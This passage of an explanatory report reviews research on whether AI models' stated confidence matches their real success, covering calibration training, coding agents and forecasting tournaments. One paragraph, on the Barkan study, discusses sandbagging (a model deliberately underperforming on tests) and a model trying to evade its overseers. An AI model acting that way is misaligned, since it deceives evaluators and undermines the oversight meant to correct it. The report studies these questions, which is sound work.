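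In four models that answered without reasoning first, ratings in words predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher across eight combinations of model and test. Ratings in digits mostly showed the same gap, but token probabilities showed no consistent gap. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the choice but predicted correctness barely better than chance. Ratings from four reasoning models also followed the choice more closely than correctness.

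A stated 78% may therefore partly reflect how likely the model is to stick with its proposal. Kumaran tested answers to questions, so applying this to plans is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model that has chosen to write to the reviewers would tend to state a high chance of success because it has already made that choice.

A model's written confidence can also stay the same when its answers vary more from run to run. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events. As sampling randomness increased, the share of runs that gave the model's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but its average written confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%. Forecasts to which it assigned about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

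A probe on the same model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written numbers. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe improved calibration but not discrimination. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which made the forecaster, but they found larger calibration gains on two models from another developer.

The reasons a model writes next to its number may not reveal much either. In the same study, the researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A larger model from the same family stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it skip its reasoning.

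### What post-training changed

Research on whether models can predict their own accuracy grew quickly from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to the token "True". They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Both methods worked fairly well, but the second was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that other researchers trained GPT-3 in 2022 to write its confidence as a percentage.

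OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then found that calibration could get worse during post-training, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterward.

A likely reason is that the two stages reward different things. The first stage, pre-training, applies the logarithmic score to the model's probabilities for the next token, so the model scores best when those probabilities are accurate. A reward for giving a good answer doesn't encourage accurate probabilities in the same way. Sarfati and colleagues point out that when training rewards only right answers, a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious guess, so calibration can worsen even while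 accuracy improves.

Post-training does not push every model in the same direction, however. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. If *S* is the stated chance of success and *F* the stated chance of failure, both in per cent, a model's score is

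*S* − (100 − *F*) = *S* + *F* − 100.

In one exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8, which counts as pessimistic. Over all the scenarios, GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, an optimistic score. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages, up to +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7.

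"Optimistic" is a doubtful label for a positive score, because the formula treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A positive score means that a model rates outcomes as more likely when the question asks about them. The scenarios have no known results, so nobody can say whether the model overrated success or failure. Average answers from a smaller pilot run show how much this matters:

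| Model | Average chance of success (%) | Average chance of failure (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success on average. Cho and Koshiyama say GPT-5.4-mini scored high because it inflated both answers.

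The test is more convincing as a check on consistency. In the same study, replacing one unfavourable sentence in a scenario with a favourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points on average and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. But when a scenario gave the actual rate, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated it.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models with their base versions, which had no post-training. Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models, made by Alibaba, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised the scores of all four Llama models, made by Meta, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. A Gemma model's score rose by 53.5 points and a Mistral model's fell by 2.8. Each pair shares the same pre-training, so this is fairly strong evidence that post-training changes the answers. The evidence is weaker for the Mistral model and the two largest Llama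 models, because their base versions often gave unusable answers.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the model families differ because Qwen's post-training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They had no base versions of the Claude models, so they could not tell whether Anthropic's post-training produced the negative scores.

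### Rewarding honest confidence

If training can damage calibration, a different reward might repair it. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame the usual way of grading models, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who train or select models by these scores will favour models that always guess.

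"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes announcing a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. If the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, so a model gains by answering only when its chance is higher. This scoring encourages a model to answer only when it is likely enough to be right, but does not by itself teach it to state an accurate percentage.

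Damani and colleagues (2025) reward the percentage directly. Their method gives one point for a right answer and then subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *f*, the expected reward is

*q* − [(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *q*² − (*f* − *q*)².

The model's average score is highest, at *q*², when it states *f* = *q*. Since *q*² rises with *q*, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 78% chance of being right, it scores 0.61 on average by saying 78% and 0.56 by saying 100%.

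Not every proper score would work here. Suppose the reward subtracted the logarithmic score instead. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero, so the model would get a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

In practice, accuracy and calibration can also conflict during training. For this reason, a newer method that Sarfati and colleagues describe trains the answer and the confidence statement separately. Rewarding calibration also requires cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for release decisions, so it matters whether calibration learned on one kind of case carries over to another.

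### What models learn from calibration training

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested this on ten fairly small models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so errors came from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning. The researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it, then tested it on whole topics left out of training. For example, a model might train on some branches of medicine and be tested on ophthalmology.

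They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the right option, and compared it with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and at most 1% if it is wrong.

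Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the held-out topics (0.04 on average). After training, the average correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second comes from a probe on the adapted model rather than a written number. Still, the improvement was large and appeared for every model and dataset.

But the trained confidence often followed consistency more closely than it followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the held-out medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The worst confidence estimates came on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. Its accuracy there was close to zero, yet its confidence was often high and never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing.

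On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The researchers tested it on easy multiplication, which they had held out of training, but the training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test was much closer to what the model had practised. When they gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every dataset.

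Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of the 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. As similarity decreased, confidence increasingly tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy. Confidence also began to follow consistency early in training, but it began to follow accuracy only later and only on questions similar to the training data.

The researchers propose that the models learn to judge how settled their own answer is, which they can do for any question. The models also learn how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer might, but this helps only with similar questions. The researchers add that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may have no way to detect an error it makes consistently.

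Calibration training can still be useful in new areas. A competent model's consistent answers are mostly right, so consistency is often a reasonable guide to correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that its method generally improved calibration on three other sets of questions, compared with simpler training methods. Average calibration on new questions can improve even if the model remains confident in its most consistent errors.

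Those errors matter most for the 78% claim. Suppose the system's predictions rest on a false assumption that reviewers respond well to direct appeals, and it has no data on how such appeals turn out. It will predict success for nearly every letter it drafts. If someone asks it 15 times, most of the answers will agree. A probe fitted to its record on software repairs may also show high confidence, because the prediction is as settled as a correct one. These signals all come from the same false assumption, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the letter will work.

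Yax and colleagues tested small models on factual questions, and a larger model that reasons before answering may catch some of these errors. Better average calibration could make the remaining errors more harmful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily in unfamiliar cases where it is still wrong. To find out whether reviewers respond well to appeals, someone would have to look at how they answered earlier ones.

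## How well AI agents predict their own success

The most direct evidence on how well agents predict their own success comes from programming. Researchers can give an agent many pieces of code to repair, ask for its probability of success on each one, and run tests to see which repairs worked. The agents in these studies nearly always overestimated how often they would succeed. Their estimates were also of limited use for predicting which repairs would fail.

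### Before and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs and additions that change an average of about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, taking up to about 15 minutes on each. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the task and the existing code when estimating before the work, and also saw the finished changes when estimating afterwards. It could never run the tests.

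After the tasks were attempted, GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate of success was 73%, but it had solved 35% of them. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% and it had solved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% and it had solved 27%. The table also includes a third kind of estimate, where the reviewing copy had to look for bugs before giving a probability. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals for AUROC where the paper reports them.

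| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after a standard review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after a search for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after a standard review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

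Each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 of the 100 tasks. That is enough data to establish a gap of 34 points or more between estimates and results, but too little to rank the methods by AUROC. Nearly all the AUROC intervals include 0.5, the value for guessing, and they overlap heavily.

The errors tended toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish riskier tasks from safer ones.

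All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after a standard review, even though they had more information at the review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate before the work was 45%, because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to know without looking it up. After seeing tidy code, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. The explanation fits this example, but the AUROC advantage was only 0.02 to 0.09 and could be due to chance.

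In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's changes as well as their own, so bias towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's changes 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

Asking several models did not help much either. Before the work began, models from three developers all predicted the same result, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

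### Whether looking for bugs adds information

In the standard review, the reviewing copy judged whether a change was correct. In what Kaddour and colleagues call adversarial review, it looked for edge cases, gaps and ways the change could fail before giving a probability. Adversarial review lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

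In one case, an adversarial reviewer judged a change that failed more accurately than a standard reviewer did. The change was meant to make an online library catalogue include a certain identifier in its search results. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance.

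When an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks but puts its chance of success at 73%, anything that makes it more pessimistic will improve its calibration, even if the pessimism has nothing to do with the task. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far adversarial review lowered the estimates for successful and failed attempts. If the review finds real faults, it should lower the estimates for failures more.

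GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt appears to have lowered them about equally in both cases. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Estimates would fall more on failures if the models were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

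They also compared adversarial review with Platt scaling, a recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to convert each stated probability into a corrected one. Platt scaling corrected GPT's overconfidence far better. It lowered the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review.

The 0.01 may be too optimistic, though, because Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, and a curve looks better on the data used to fit it. GPT's standard estimates also barely separated successes from failures, so the curve probably moved nearly all of them close to the 35% average. Estimates that are nearly the same don't help anyone decide which changes to check.

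If someone asked the held-back system to list the ways its letter might fail before giving a probability, its answer would probably be lower than 78%. Without a record of how similar letters turned out, nobody could tell whether the lower number reflected a real weakness in the letter or only a general shift toward pessimism.

### Deciding which jobs to take

An inflated estimate does harm when someone acts on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by letting models decline work. They began by asking each model only to read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt, before trying it. They warned the models that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake.

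Every model was overconfident despite the warning, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short task in its reasoning and report the result as a forecast.

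In a second experiment, each model received nine programming job offers in a row. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had worked. The model could see this history during later offers.

To build the offers, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all the models they had tested could solve and 193 that none could. They arranged these in all 512 possible patterns of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each offer had a 50% chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would accept half of them and make an average profit of 50 cents per offer. This design leaves out tasks that only some models can solve, which may be the hardest to judge.

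According to the models' instructions, failing a task after accepting the offer was a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, kept accepting offers nearly as often and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer. Yet every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although each could do only half of the tasks.

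Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit rose even though its AUROC did not. This can happen when a model lowers all its estimates. Suppose a model accepts any job that it gives at least a 70% chance of success. It gives 90% to jobs it completes 70% of the time and 75% to jobs it completes 30% of the time. It accepts both kinds and, with equal numbers of each, makes no profit. After some failures it lowers every estimate by 10 points, to 80% and 65%. It now accepts only the better jobs and earns an average of 0.70 − 0.30 = $0.40 on each. It ranks the jobs exactly as before and is still overconfident, but the worse jobs now fall below its threshold.

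### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. A model that believes it has an 80% chance of success expects to earn 0.80 − 0.20 = $0.60, so it has good reason to accept. If its real chance is 50%, the expected profit is zero. On this view, the models lost money because they overestimated their chances.

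The researchers checked whether each model used a consistent threshold, accepting above it and declining below it. The threshold could vary with the money the model had earned so far. With the best-fitting thresholds, this rule correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They then worked out how each model valued money. Let *w* be the money earned so far, *u*(*w*) its value to the model and *t* the threshold. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good, so

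*t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Rearranging gives the weight of losing a dollar relative to gaining one:

[*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)] / [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A model that treats gains and losses equally has a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 70%, losing a dollar counts 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models gave losses more weight than gains. This risk aversion partly made up for their overconfidence, because a higher threshold screens out some bad jobs even when the estimates are too high.

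Barkan and colleagues also note that the calculated value of money always rose with the amount, as it should for a rational agent. This adds little evidence of rationality, because the ratio *t* / (1 − *t*) is positive for every threshold between 0% and 100%, so the calculated value rises whatever the model does. The evidence for rationality is therefore the consistent threshold, which has another possible explanation. Each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, so it may have fitted the estimate to a decision it was already likely to make. Kumaran similarly found that confidence ratings follow a model's commitment to its answer.

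Under either explanation, a system that states a 78% chance of success will tend to act as though it had one, so a sensible-looking decision is not evidence that the figure is correct.

Poor self-assessment can also limit the harm an AI does, and better calibration would remove that limit. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions but thinks it can solve all of them. To score 50, it fails 50 questions chosen at random and tries to answer the rest, but gets only about 35 right. A score that far below the target may make the sandbagging easier to detect. Poor self-assessment would also hinder a model trying to evade its overseers, if a failed attempt gave it away.

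### Confidence during the work

If an agent's estimates became more accurate as it gathered evidence during a long task, a user could stop a failing attempt early. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Between the first and last, the average estimated probability of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

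This brought GPT's and Gemini's confidence closer to their real success rates and put Claude's 10 points below its real rate. But confidence fell on both successful and failed attempts, and Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, while GPT's stayed at about 0.53. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes the rise could be luck. A user who stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have abandoned those that were going to succeed and those that were going to fail at similar rates.

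Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked for an estimate after every tool call (each command or piece of code the agent ran). They tested ten models on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 calls per task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail.

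The two studies used different models and tasks. In Kaddour's, a copy of the agent made the estimates while looking for signs of trouble, whereas in Barkan's the working agent estimated its own chances. Any of these differences might explain why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. In both, most models became little or no better at separating successes from failures. Four of Barkan's ten models were significantly better at this after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

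Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, studied five newer or differently built models on simulated shopping, household chores and copies of real websites. The models' confidence exceeded their success rate in every setting. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev concludes that such confidence is useful for ranking attempts but needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a probability.

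Part of that error may arise because the agents rated their confidence in an action, while Matsnev compared the ratings with success on the whole task. An agent can be right that opening a product page is a good move and still buy the wrong product.

Even the agents' ability to give successes higher confidence than failures varied with the task and prompt. For GPT-5.1, the AUROC of the last confidence rating was between 0.81 and 0.95 on shopping and chores, depending on the prompt. On the copied websites, it was 0.71 and 0.73 with two of the prompts and 0.42 with the third, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

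A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can assess its chances well. Failed attempts at the household chores tended to be longer, so Matsnev ranked GPT-5.1's attempts by length alone, with the shortest judged most likely to succeed. This gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, higher than that of the agent's own last rating under every prompt. An agent's confidence is therefore evidence of foresight only if it predicts success better than the length of the attempt does.

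### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The agents in Kaddour's study failed most of their tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks probably explains part of their overconfidence. People are also most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), people predicted whether they would pass three increasingly difficult levels of a task. They underestimated their chances on the first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chances on the two harder levels, even after passing the first.

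*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses before they saw the results. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting made-up answers. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

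Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

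*P* = Σ *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, for ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *S*ᵢ is the chance of living to age *i*, given the age already reached, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Unlike a normal test, this gives the true probability of each answer instead of one right-or-wrong result.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of success was only 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%. Between the hardest and easiest versions, the true chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

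That difference is enough to produce the hard-easy effect, without any vanity or wishful thinking. If confidence changes only about half as much as the real chance of success, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Subtracting the average overconfidence of 9 points from every estimate would therefore be a poor correction. Confidence would still be about 16 points too high on the hardest LifeEval questions, and it would become about 20 points too low on the easiest.

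On LifeEval, the five models that reason before answering had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the average true chance of 54.2%. The six others had an average confidence of 66.5%, but their average true chance was 52.8%. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence more to the difficulty of the task. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same whether it had to be right within one year or within 20.

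Reasoning did not help in the same way on Barkan's longer programming tasks. This is probably because doing well on LifeEval depends on knowing how long people live, which a model can recall and use in a calculation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may even have seen the life tables in training. A model has no similar table of how often it succeeds at a particular kind of repair.

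Cues other than a task's difficulty can change an AI's stated confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 stated higher confidence when told to act as an expert and lower confidence when told to act as a novice, while their accuracy barely changed. A system told that it is a skilled negotiator might therefore give its letter a higher chance of success without writing a better one.

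### Training an agent to foresee failure

The agents described so far received no special training in predicting their own results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. In the main experiment, it trained on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and attempted each task six times.

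Each estimate the agent made during an attempt was scored against the attempt's final result. The reward included 1 minus the Brier score of each estimate, which favours estimates that match the real chance of success. A smaller term discouraged estimates from either bunching together or going to extremes, depending on the version.

An agent's estimates can rank successful attempts above failed ones because they reflect how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or whether it has reached a stage that reveals the result. An agent that always gives 90% to fetching a mug and 10% to heating a potato will have a good AUROC if fetching the mug is easier, even though it cannot tell a promising attempt at heating the potato from a hopeless one.

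To separate these causes, Hathidara computed AUROC in several ways. Comparing tasks by the agent's average confidence shows whether it knows which tasks are hard. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of how far the attempt has gone, leaving only the agent's foresight about the attempt itself.

On ALFWorld, training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising hard tasks sooner. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain. No version met the standard Hathidara had set in advance for this comparison.

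Results were more encouraging in a second environment, TextWorld, where the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step (95% interval 0.11 to 0.43) and by 0.07 over the first three steps. There was no gain over whole attempts.

The improvement in calibration looks much larger on ALFWorld, where the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara says much of this came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because the agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts and failed attempts last longer. Training lowered the average estimate from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

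The Brier scores show that little else changed over the full set of steps. An agent that said 5.7% every time would score 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Their advantage over a constant forecast was somewhat larger in the first three steps, when a warning is most useful. An agent that always said 20.1% would score 0.161 on those steps, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

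Even so, the training made the estimates more useful for deciding when to let the agent continue. Of the early steps in the top tenth for confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% did after. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

### Newer models and less checkable tasks

Most of these studies use programming, games or questions with known answers. An agent repairing a program can read the code that will decide whether the repair works. The held-back system cannot inspect its reviewers' reasoning in the same way, and its success may not be clear-cut. Kaddour and colleagues caution that overconfidence may take a different form where success is ambiguous or subjective. A 38-point gap on software repairs is therefore a reason to doubt the 78% claim, but it doesn't justify subtracting 38 points from that figure.

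Developers have also released successors to the models in these studies, and more capable models do not always assess themselves better. In Barkan's short programming tasks, the more capable Claude models predicted their success better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. In the job-offer experiment, Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Claude Sonnet models. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the step-by-step experiment, was the only one that became much less overconfident as it worked.

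A newer model can also be better calibrated without being better at predicting which tasks it will complete. Suppose an agent estimates a 77% chance of success on every task while its success rate rises from 22% to 77% because it has become better at programming. Its overconfidence falls from 55 points to zero, but its estimates still don't distinguish the 23% of tasks it will fail from the rest. To find out whether a new model predicts its own success better than an old one, testers would need tasks about as hard for the new model as the old tasks were for the old one, and would need to compare AUROC as well as overconfidence.

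## How well AI systems forecast public events

AI systems forecast public events such as elections, oil prices and company results much better than agents judge their own programming. The best are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. This is the strongest evidence that an AI's stated probability can deserve trust, though most of it concerns overall accuracy rather than calibration.

### How a forecasting test works

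The organisers write each question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. They collect the forecasts in advance and score them later with a measure such as the Brier score. One question from early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so organisers often compare AI systems with superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) or with prediction market prices. A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies that traders think the event has about a 36% chance of happening.

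The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, with 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the rest from databases of, for example, share prices and economic statistics. The leaderboard takes the Brier score *B*, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and converts it into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*).

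A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

### Accuracy against the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model review their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results do not rule out a real difference in accuracy.

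The superforecasters still had the highest overall score that month, 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod's own model was fourth with 67.7. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), reports that Cassi's system beat the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on the market questions alone in August. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

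The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. The newest AI systems answered different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. That adjustment changes over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

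The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots (automated forecasters) answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals had not answered, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect the selection. It then compared the combined forecasts of these ten bots with those of the professionals.

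On Metaculus's scale, zero means that the bot team and the professional team did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were still stronger individually, and nine of the ten beat every bot on total score.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

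The Cup is weaker evidence than the spring comparison, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. It also gives the most points to forecasts that are closest to the truth for the longest time, which may favour bots that can check the news all day. A month before the result, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compared such tournament successes to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies.

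### Whether the percentages are calibrated

A good Brier score only loosely limits how badly calibrated a forecaster can be. A score of 0.06 would be excellent on most sets of questions, yet it guarantees only that the expected calibration error (ECE) is below about 0.25, so calibration needs its own test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced a live test called Prophet Arena, lists calibrated uncertainty among the strengths of language models, based on results from more than 1,300 resolved events. It also found that they were weak at combining information and at forecasting events that were close to being resolved.

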